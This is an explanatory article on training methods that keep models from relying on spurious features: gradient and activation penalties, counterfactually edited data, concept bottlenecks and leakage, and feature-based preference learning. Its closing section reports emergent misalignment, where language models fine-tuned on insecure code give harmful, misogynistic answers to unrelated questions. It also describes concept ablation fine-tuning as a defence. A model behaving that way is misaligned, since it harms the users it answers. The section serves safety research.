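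Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on others. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as a feature in the celebrity photographs, the model became more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings.

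## Penalising a model for looking in the wrong place

Adversarial training treats all parts of an image alike, so it cannot favour the object over the background. People can give more precise guidance by marking the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a training penalty that shrinks the model's input gradient on the marked parts, so that small changes to them have little effect on the output.

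### The formula

For a classifier, the loss is

Σₙₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class.

The second term is new. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked part j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked parts add nothing to the penalty. The derivative is the input gradient, here the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities over the classes changes with part j. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradient on irrelevant parts, rather than enlarge it on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant part should be.

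The third term is a standard penalty on large weights, which makes the model's output vary more smoothly.

The weight λ₁ sets how much the marks count relative to the labels. The usual way to choose such a number, testing several values on held-out data, doesn't work here because those data contain the same spurious feature, so models that use it score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the labels hardly counted and the model did no better than guessing.

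A toy experiment shows that the penalty can determine which rule a network learns when more than one fits the training data. The 5-by-5 colour images could be classified perfectly by checking either whether the four corner pixels matched or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. Ordinary training produced the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, switched the network to the top-row rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

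### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4-by-4 grey square to a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 3 had a square of brightness 180. In the test images, the brightness was random.

On the original digits, a small network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to 96%.

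This is close to the ideal case for the method. The spurious feature occupies a few known pixels, the digit can be read without them, and the researchers had placed the squares themselves, so they knew exactly what to mark. (They also tried a version without human marks, which retrains the network repeatedly and penalises whatever the previous network relied on.)

### Penalising the whole input

If people mark every part of every input, the penalty applies to the whole gradient and no longer reflects any human judgement. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that this is nearly the same as double backpropagation, a method from 1992, and tests it as a defence against adversarial examples.

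Adversarial training with a small limit on the attacker's changes is roughly the same as adding the length of the loss gradient to the loss, while double backpropagation adds its square. This is because changing an input by a small amount δ raises the loss by about the gradient times δ, so with an L2 limit of ε, the largest possible rise is about ε times the gradient's length. Lunk and colleagues' theorem also links adversarial training to small gradients. With larger limits, adversarial training and gradient penalties differ, because the gradient describes the loss only near the input.

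In Ross's experiments, the gradient penalty worked about as well as adversarial training against adversarial examples made for other networks, and less well when the attacker had access to the network itself. He mostly used single-step attacks, which networks can learn to resist without resisting stronger ones, so this is weak evidence about which method is more robust. Fooling the gradient-penalised network apparently took changes that people could see. When Ross showed altered digits to 11 people, they thought 16.4% of those made to fool the penalised network looked most like the attacker's target digit, compared with 2.0% of those made to fool an ordinary network.

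A uniform penalty can't replace the marks, though. In Decoy MNIST, it doesn't indicate whether the model should use the digit or the grey square.

### The argument for using marks

The case for penalising marked regions rests on three premises:

1. The marks are right. They cover the features that the model should not use, and no others.
2. The input gradient shows what the model uses.
3. If the gradient on the marked parts is close to zero at the training inputs, the model does not rely on those parts for other inputs either.

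If all three held, a strong enough penalty would remove every rule that uses a marked feature from the consistent set and leave the rest.

### Getting the marks right

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) deliberately damaged the marks in Decoy MNIST and in a similar set of skin images, then trained networks with a newer version of the penalty. Enlarging the marks did the most harm because they then also covered core features. Moving them also lowered accuracy, but shrinking them made little difference. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to worry more about the quality of the marks than the number.

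Even careful marks can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as the shape and colour of the digits in ColorMNIST. Other features have no location. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied models that grade learners' spoken English. One model's grades correlated at 0.874 with the number of words spoken, compared with 0.659 for human examiners' grades, so learners might be able to raise their score just by talking for longer. The model works from a transcript, and the word count is not one of its inputs, so there is no word-count gradient to penalise.

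Gao and colleagues instead penalise the correlation itself:

loss = −ρ(model's grades, examiners' grades) + λ · ρ(model's grades, word count)

where ρ is the correlation between two rankings. With λ at about 0.13, the model's correlation with word count fell to the examiners' level, at little cost in agreement with their grades. Higher values reduced both correlations more sharply. The examiners' level is a more sensible target than zero, since better speakers do tend to say more. But a model could match it and still reward padding that an examiner would notice.

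### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The premise about other inputs is the weakest of the three. The function tanh(10x) is almost exactly 1 when x is 1 and almost exactly −1 when x is −1, and its gradient at both points is about 0.00000008. If x is a marked feature that takes only these two values in training, a penalty on the squared gradient is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, negligible even when multiplied by 1,000. Yet changing x from 1 to −1 reverses the output. The gradient reaches 10 at x = 0, but the penalty has no effect there because no training input has that value.

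The same example counts against the premise that the gradient shows what the model uses, because a gradient-based attribution map would give x almost no importance even though x completely determines the output. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from a decision boundary, and their use of log probabilities partly protects against this. If tanh(10x) were a two-class model's probability, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the gradient in their formula would have a size of about 20 at both points, because the logarithm of a probability keeps changing as the probability nears zero. But the logarithm doesn't help with units inside a network, which can flatten out in the same way before the final probability.

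*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a small network trained on two-dimensional data. Only the horizontal dimension was supposed to matter, so the right decision boundary was a vertical line. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was almost vertical near every training point but curved in between. A strong penalty on the network's weights straightened it. The paper also proves that in Gaussian processes, a flexible family of functions, the output can still depend on the irrelevant feature when the gradient is zero at every training point, unless the functions are very smooth. However, smoothing also limits how sharply the model can respond to core features.

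Some of the success of gradient penalties may come from smoothing. Ghitu and colleagues varied both the share of Decoy MNIST images with marks and the weight penalty. For Ross and colleagues' method and several later ones, accuracy fell quickly as the weight penalty moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of marked images. This can't explain the original Decoy MNIST result, since Ross and colleagues used the same weight penalty with and without marks, but it casts doubt on later comparisons in which researchers tuned the weight penalty for some methods and not others.

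### Repairs

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) object in *Right for Better Reasons* that an input gradient treats the model as fixed. They use influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if the training data changed. They found that this corrected classifiers in considerably less training time than input gradients did.

Both methods have to differentiate a gradient, which is slow, and both can fail in deep networks. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found that a spurious feature could reappear in a network's deeper layers even when training had penalised the gradient at the input. They therefore penalise activity inside the network:

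penalty = average over layers of Σ |marks, shrunk to fit the layer × the layer's activity|

This works for convolutional networks, where each position in a layer corresponds to a region of the image. It requires no second derivatives. ResNet-18 trained at 36.7 batches per second with this method, compared with 12.5 for the gradient penalty and 7.3 for influence functions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on chest X-rays, adding the letters "ABC" to the normal ones and "XYZ" to those showing pneumonia. They then swapped the letters in the test images. One of three network designs still relied on the letters when trained with the gradient penalty, and a different one did when trained with influence functions. With the activation penalty, all three designs did about as well as networks trained on clean images. The activation penalty also did best on knee X-rays, where networks trained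 with the other two methods still relied noticeably on the letters. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using validation images with the wrong letters, so they assumed that the designer already has inputs that distinguish a network relying on the letters from one that doesn't.

They also tried replacing human marks with automatic ones. A "teacher" network, trained on clean images amounting to 1% of the dataset, marked whatever it treated as unimportant. This worked well for pneumonia, but for the knee X-rays only one of the three designs kept good accuracy, and that design still depended somewhat on the letters.

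The activation penalty still applies only at the training images. Heo and colleagues address this by altering the marked region and training the network to give the same label, which is adversarial training confined to that region. This becomes harder as the marked region grows, because the attack can't search all the possible changes. They illustrate the difficulty with a linear model that has D marked features, each equal to the answer, and one core feature equal to the answer plus noise with a variance of 1/K. Training with random changes to the marked features gives the core feature a weight of K/(K + D), which is only 10% when K is 10 and D is 90. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the alterations with the gradient penalty.

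### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues' own method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient anywhere near each training input:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here ℓ is the usual loss, m is the mask of marked parts, ⊙ multiplies part by part, and ξ is any change up to a limit ε. In the tanh example, a neighbourhood that extends 1 from each training point includes x = 0, where the gradient is 10, so the penalty is large. A neighbourhood of 0.5 is too small, because the largest gradient within it is only about 0.002.

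Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so the method has three approximate versions. One takes the worst of a random sample of changes, and another searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent. Both may underestimate the maximum. The third, certified version calculates an upper limit on the gradient by tracking the range of values each part of the network could take. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST, on photographs of skin lesions (where about half the benign cases include a coloured patch) and on microscope images of plants.

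| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Heo and colleagues' combined method | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| R4, search version | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified version | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

On the skin lesions, Ross and colleagues' penalty lowered the average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network becoming insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion. The certified version of R4 raised the average to 85.4%, so removing the spurious feature didn't have to reduce accuracy in this case.

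R4 also needs fewer marks. Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of the training examples is enough, and on Decoy MNIST the certified version kept its accuracy until no marks were left. But its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers in the network, and its upper limits become too loose to be useful in large networks. For BERT, a language model, they used the other versions. They added "spielberg" to the start of positive film reviews and "jonah" to the start of negative ones in training, then assigned the words at random in the test. The search version reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 64.7% for the original penalty.

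### Better maps without better behaviour

Researchers often judge these methods by whether a model's attribution maps match what people marked. A match makes an explanation plausible to people, but it doesn't show that the model has changed how it decides. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models with expert-drawn masks, including some for medical images. The methods they tried improved accuracy when conditions changed, but the size of the improvement wasn't strongly related to how well the methods corrected the maps.

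Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this more systematically. They placed pictures of ten classes of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious features: a coloured patch in the top left corner, a background whose subject was associated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The spurious feature matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

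They compared four additions to the usual loss, all based on a mask of the clothing.

| Objective | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Invariance | The share of the attribution map that lies outside the clothing |
| Alignment | Any mismatch between the attribution map and the mask |
| Sufficiency | Classification errors on a copy of the image showing only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | Confidence in any class on a copy with the clothing removed |

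Invariance and Alignment act on the attribution map, which was the input gradient during training. They raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But on test images with the spurious feature assigned at random, they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency changed the maps less and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Uncertainty rarely helped. The results were similar for the two network designs, though the transformer started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

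The improvement also depended on the type of map, and was clearest in maps based on gradients and weaker in maps made by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. One would expect this if training had partly altered the gradients without altering the model's rule. Dembinsky and colleagues describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

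The study does not directly test Ross and colleagues' formula, because Invariance penalises the share of the map outside the clothing. A network can reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the clothing while remaining just as sensitive to the patch. The researchers also did not test R4 or activation penalties, and their images were artificial. On the other hand, they chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on images with random spurious features, which should make all four look better than they are.

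The location of the spurious feature also mattered. Sufficiency helped most with patches and strongly predictive backgrounds, which the mask removes cleanly. It helped less with the colour cast, because the clothing is still tinted after it is cut out from the image. Tests on images showing only the clothing or only the spurious feature confirmed that Sufficiency had shifted the networks towards the clothing when the two could be separated.

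Several of these gains came with lower accuracy on test images where the spurious feature was still informative. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that this drop is not simply a failure, because using the spurious feature raises a model's score on such a test. If the patch matched the label in 95% of images, a model that used only the patch would score 95% on that test and 10% once the patch was random. The drop matters only if the patch will be as reliable in use as it was in training. Combining all four objectives often caused larger drops in accuracy on this test and did not reliably combine their benefits.

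The researchers also measured fidelity, meaning whether the parts a map ranks as important are the ones that change the model's prediction. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of map they tried. An ordinary network's map can have high fidelity because it highlights the patch the network is using, so a designer can't use fidelity alone to check that a model relies on the right feature.

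Sufficiency also fails to rule out a network that relies on the patch whenever there is one and on the clothing otherwise. Such a network does well on the clothing-only copies, which have no patch, and almost as well on the full training images when the patch is 95% reliable. Ruling it out requires images in which the patch and the clothing conflict and the label matches the clothing.

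## Teaching with edited examples, named concepts and stated preferences

Dembinsky and colleagues used cut-out pictures of clothing to put human judgement into the training data. Other methods also put it into the data, or into the structure of the model, without directly modifying the gradients. In these methods, people rewrite examples, list the concepts a model may use, or say which features their preferences depend on.

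### Changing an example just enough to change its label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8.

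The two versions of a review share almost everything else, such as genre, plot and length. A rule that uses only the shared features gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Each pair therefore supplies a distinguishing input, even if the editor never thinks about which features are spurious.

In the four-feature example, suppose editors take the four training inputs, flip A and the label, and leave B, C and D alone. This fixes four more of the 16 answers, so the number of rules that fit drops from 4,096 to 256 (2^8). The edits rule out both "follow B" and "follow C", even though the editors can't see C. The remaining rules still differ on inputs where B and C disagree. If the edits had accidentally flipped C too, "follow C" would still fit.

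Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on about 1,700 reviews and their edited versions and compared them with models trained on 3,400 unedited reviews. The table shows the results for BERT and for a linear model that uses word frequencies.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
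| Linear, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, unedited only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The linear model had used "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Editors left these words in place, so the words appeared equally often under both labels and stopped predicting either. The edits reduced accuracy on original reviews by less than two points.

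The large gains on edited reviews may partly come from the models learning how editors write, since BERT, when trained to tell edited reviews from originals, was right 77.3% of the time. The Amazon reviews are a better test because nobody had edited them. Four of the five models did better on them after training with edits.

### Edits cover only what editors think of

Results were less encouraging on a second task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained a language model on 8,300 examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, most of them edited. On text from other sources, it did no better than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary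 examples. The edited set was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second says that two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also work, but because the label changes here while the number stays the same, a learner could infer from this pair that the number is irrelevant. They prove for a linear model that editing too few of the core features can make it perform worse than no editing at all.

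They then sorted real edits by type. Models trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type, but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Models trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 74.9% and 69.3% on these tests, respectively. With the total number of examples fixed, covering more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources.

Editors also strengthened an existing spurious correlation between negation and contradiction, because they often created contradictions by adding words like "not". On a test where negation words appear without a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training with the edits and 57.5% after training without them.

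The benefit of edits may shrink as models improve. On text from other sources, BERT did slightly better when trained with edits than without (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

Researchers now often use language models to write the edits, a shift that *COFFEQA* (2026) traces. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that, on one of its two datasets, training on such edits generally made models more accurate on human-edited examples across several languages. Using a language model to write the edits saves labour, but the model then determines which changes alter the label, so a person has to check those changes before anyone can call the features human-endorsed.

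### Deciding from named concepts alone

Like Stammer and colleagues' system, a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then bases its answer on them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into one score per concept and f turns the scores into an answer. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

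error on the answer + λ · error on the concepts

where λ sets how closely the scores have to match the labels.

Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts to identify 200 bird species, and ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. They also made a version of the bird task in which each species appeared against its own kind of background in training and a different kind in the test.

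| Training | Error on birds | Typical error on X-ray grades | Error on birds with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 17.5% | 0.441 | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | 48.2% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds but not on X-rays, where doctors use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. A doctor can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error on X-rays fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

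Backgrounds mattered less because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears in front of many backgrounds. But the bottleneck models still got nearly half the birds wrong. The restriction applies only to f, so g can still use the background to detect black wings. The joint model got about 3% of concepts wrong on ordinary birds and 7%, or roughly eight of the 112 per image, with changed backgrounds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the parts of the input such models used to predict concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

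### How a forbidden feature gets through the bottleneck

Even an accurate concept score can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the only concept on its list is "brown wings", which some birds of both kinds have. For a brown-winged bird, g gives a score of 0.70 if the background is forest and 0.71 if it is water. Someone reading either score would conclude that the bird probably has brown wings, which is correct. But f can calculate

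1,000 × score − 705

which is −5 for the forest and +5 for the water. The usual conversion to a probability makes these a 0.7% and a 99.3% chance of a waterbird. The background has decided the answer, and the model's concept accuracy is perfect.

Joint training encourages this because any extra information in the scores reduces the error on the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a task with three independent yes/no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two concepts are. A network given the true values of only two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores must have carried information about the third.

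They also found leakage when g had never been trained on the answer. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The true concept labels were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The "is a 4" score reflects how much an image looks like a 4, which varies from digit to digit.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.70 and 0.71. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on data where the concepts were uninformative, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts, even meaningless ones, can reveal a lot about an image. A safer design also trains f on the true concept labels, so that it cannot learn what else the predicted ones reveal.

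Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts, so the model may encode this information in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for no medical reason. They found that their measures predicted well how models would respond to such corrections.

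However, a model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer directly from the image.

### Incomplete lists and machine-written ones

Leakage is most tempting when the list leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete and that models should be allowed some leakage. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed channels identified 73.3%.

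The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized wrong answers when all the named concepts had their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five most important channels for a species were also among the top five in the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the information missing from the concepts and leaves each concept open to correction.

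This definition allows spurious features, because it requires the unnamed channels to keep everything in the image that helps predict the answer, including the background if it is predictive. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem with neural networks. Someone who wants a model to use only endorsed features would have to accept the 26-point gap when the list of features is short.

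Language models can propose more concepts for the list, and vision-language models can label images with them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones, and that the approach requires concepts that can be put into words and a labelling model that is competent in the field. The approach doesn't prevent leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy.

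### Saying which features matter

The same problem arises in training agents, because many reward functions can explain the same human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outcomes and a model learns a reward function that agrees with their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask people which features their choices depended on. They build on research by Bobu and others into giving robots representations that contain only the features relevant to a task.

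In their main experiment, people choose between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The reward is a weighted sum of these six features. Each coefficient is a whole number from −2 to 2, so there are 5⁶ (15,625) possible reward functions.

A comparison of two mushrooms rules out the functions that rank them the other way or equally. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the ranking, so each mushroom ranks higher under the same number of functions. At most a fifth of the functions rank them equally, so at least 40% remain. A statement about which features matter usually rules out far more, because all the other weights must then be zero.

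| What the person provides | Reward functions left |
|---|---|
| One comparison of two mushrooms | At least 6,250 |
| "All six features matter" | 4,096 |
| "Only these three features matter" | 64 |
| "Only this feature matters" | 4 |

If every comparison halved the candidates, about 12 comparisons would reduce them from 15,625 to four. The last four are weights of −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a single feature, and one more comparison of mushrooms that differ in that feature then determines the ranking.

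Peng and colleagues use the answers in two ways. They ask which mushroom has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and add these feature comparisons to the training loss:

loss = (1 − β) · error on whole mushrooms + β · error on single features

with β at 0.5. They also assume that features a person doesn't mention are irrelevant to that choice. Swapping an irrelevant feature between the two mushrooms should then leave the preference unchanged, so k irrelevant features turn one comparison into 2 to the power k. With five, one answer yields 32 comparisons. These work like the edited reviews in reverse, since the spurious features change and the label stays the same.

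In simulations, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the standard method, especially when few features mattered. It also did better when GPT-4 converted real people's descriptions of the flights they wanted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, though with 12 people per group the study could have missed a moderate difference.

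The participants applied reward functions the researchers had given them, so the study did not test whether people can accurately report what their own preferences depend on. The method also needs a list of features that a computer can measure and swap. Peng and colleagues note that this is hard for text, where there is no simple way to swap the toxicity of two answers.

### Training on many spurious features at once

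So far, people have had to give guidance for each task separately. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can learn from many examples to avoid spurious features in general. They collected 124 spurious correlations from GPT-4o's wrong answers to questions about real images. In one, a model concludes that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each correlation, they generated ten artificial images with the same misleading feature.

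They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B on some of the correlations and tested both models on real images containing other correlations and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Real misleading images | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
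| Artificial misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Artificial misleading images and ordinary ones | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary accuracy fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts that usually work. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so fine-tuning itself does not explain the fall. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is wrong in every misleading image. This rule would make a model better on unseen correlations and worse on ordinary questions, which is what happened. Mixing in ordinary questions, which do not fit the rule, recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

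On these figures, training on the artificial images alone raises overall accuracy only if misleading images make up more than about 24% of the images given to Qwen, or 30% for Llama. Misleading images were much rarer in the original benchmarks, where reviewers attributed 194 of GPT-4o's errors on 55,911 questions to spurious features. Such training makes sense mainly where those errors are far more harmful than others.

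### What people must supply

| Method | What people supply | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Edited examples | A rewritten version of each example | The number of examples, and the number of core features the edits have to cover |
| Concept bottleneck | A list of concepts, and a label for each concept in each example | The number of examples times the number of concepts |
| Feature preferences | A list of measurable features, and a statement of which ones matter | The number of people and tasks whose preferences differ |
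| Training on varied spurious correlations | Confirmed cases in which a spurious feature misled a model | The number of different correlations |

Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes to edit each review, or 83 hours for 1,000 reviews. The researchers paid $0.65 per edit, and the whole project cost $10,778. Huang and colleagues cite a faster rate for experts, one to three minutes per edit, but add that crowd workers take about as long to write a new example as to edit an old one. Edits are therefore worth paying for only if a model learns more from each one than it would from a new example.

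Labelling 112 concepts in all 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, which in principle requires only 22,400 judgements but ignores differences between individual birds. Labelling concepts can add little work when an expert, such as a radiologist, has to look at each example anyway. Their sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unrestricted model on X-rays.

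Finding real spurious correlations takes a lot of searching. GPT-4o narrowed 11,225 errors to 1,717 candidates, and people reviewed every one. They accepted 194, and further tests with artificial images left 124, about one in 14 of the candidates.

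## Removing unwanted concepts inside a language model during training

Gradient penalties and edited examples work when someone can point to the unwanted feature in the data, which may not be possible with a large language model. In one widely used training set, the answers to ordinary coding requests contain security flaws that no comment or other text mentions. Models trained further on this code sometimes give harmful answers, including misogynistic ones, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites misaligned response rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

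At least two rules fit the insecure code: "write insecure code" and "be malicious". Marking the flawed lines would not distinguish the two rules, because both produce the same lines. The rules differ in which concept the model uses to produce those lines, so some researchers apply human judgement to the model's internal features instead.

### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, its activation. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its values. A direction is a fixed list of weights with the same length as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the activation points in that direction. If a direction represents malice, a high score suggests the model is using the concept of malice.

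Models store many features in overlapping directions, so a single entry in an activation rarely means much to a person. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most. A sparse autoencoder, which Elimadi used on GPT-2, learns a large dictionary of directions, each of which ideally matches a concept a person could name.

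### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and compare its activations with the original model's. Use principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find the directions that matter most in the difference.
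2. For each direction, collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly. A person or another language model reads them and judges whether the direction represents an unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, this time removing the unwanted directions from its activations at a few layers.
4. Stop removing the directions and use the model normally.

To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, the third step replaces h with its projection

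h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the score described above. For several directions at once, the formula is h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.

Suppose activations have only two entries and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The activation (5, 5) has a score of 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only in how much of the unwanted concept they contained, so after the projection the next layer receives the same input for both.

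The projection also applies when training works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, so the earlier layers get no signal to add malice in that direction, even if more malice would help the model fit the data. The model keeps the concept it had before fine-tuning and can use it again once the projection stops, but fine-tuning should not have strengthened it.

Removing a direction can damage other features that overlap with it. In the example, a wanted feature along (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), which is 80% as long.

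### Results on emergent misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They then tested a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Instead of steps 1 and 2, they subtracted the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones, and removed that single direction during training.

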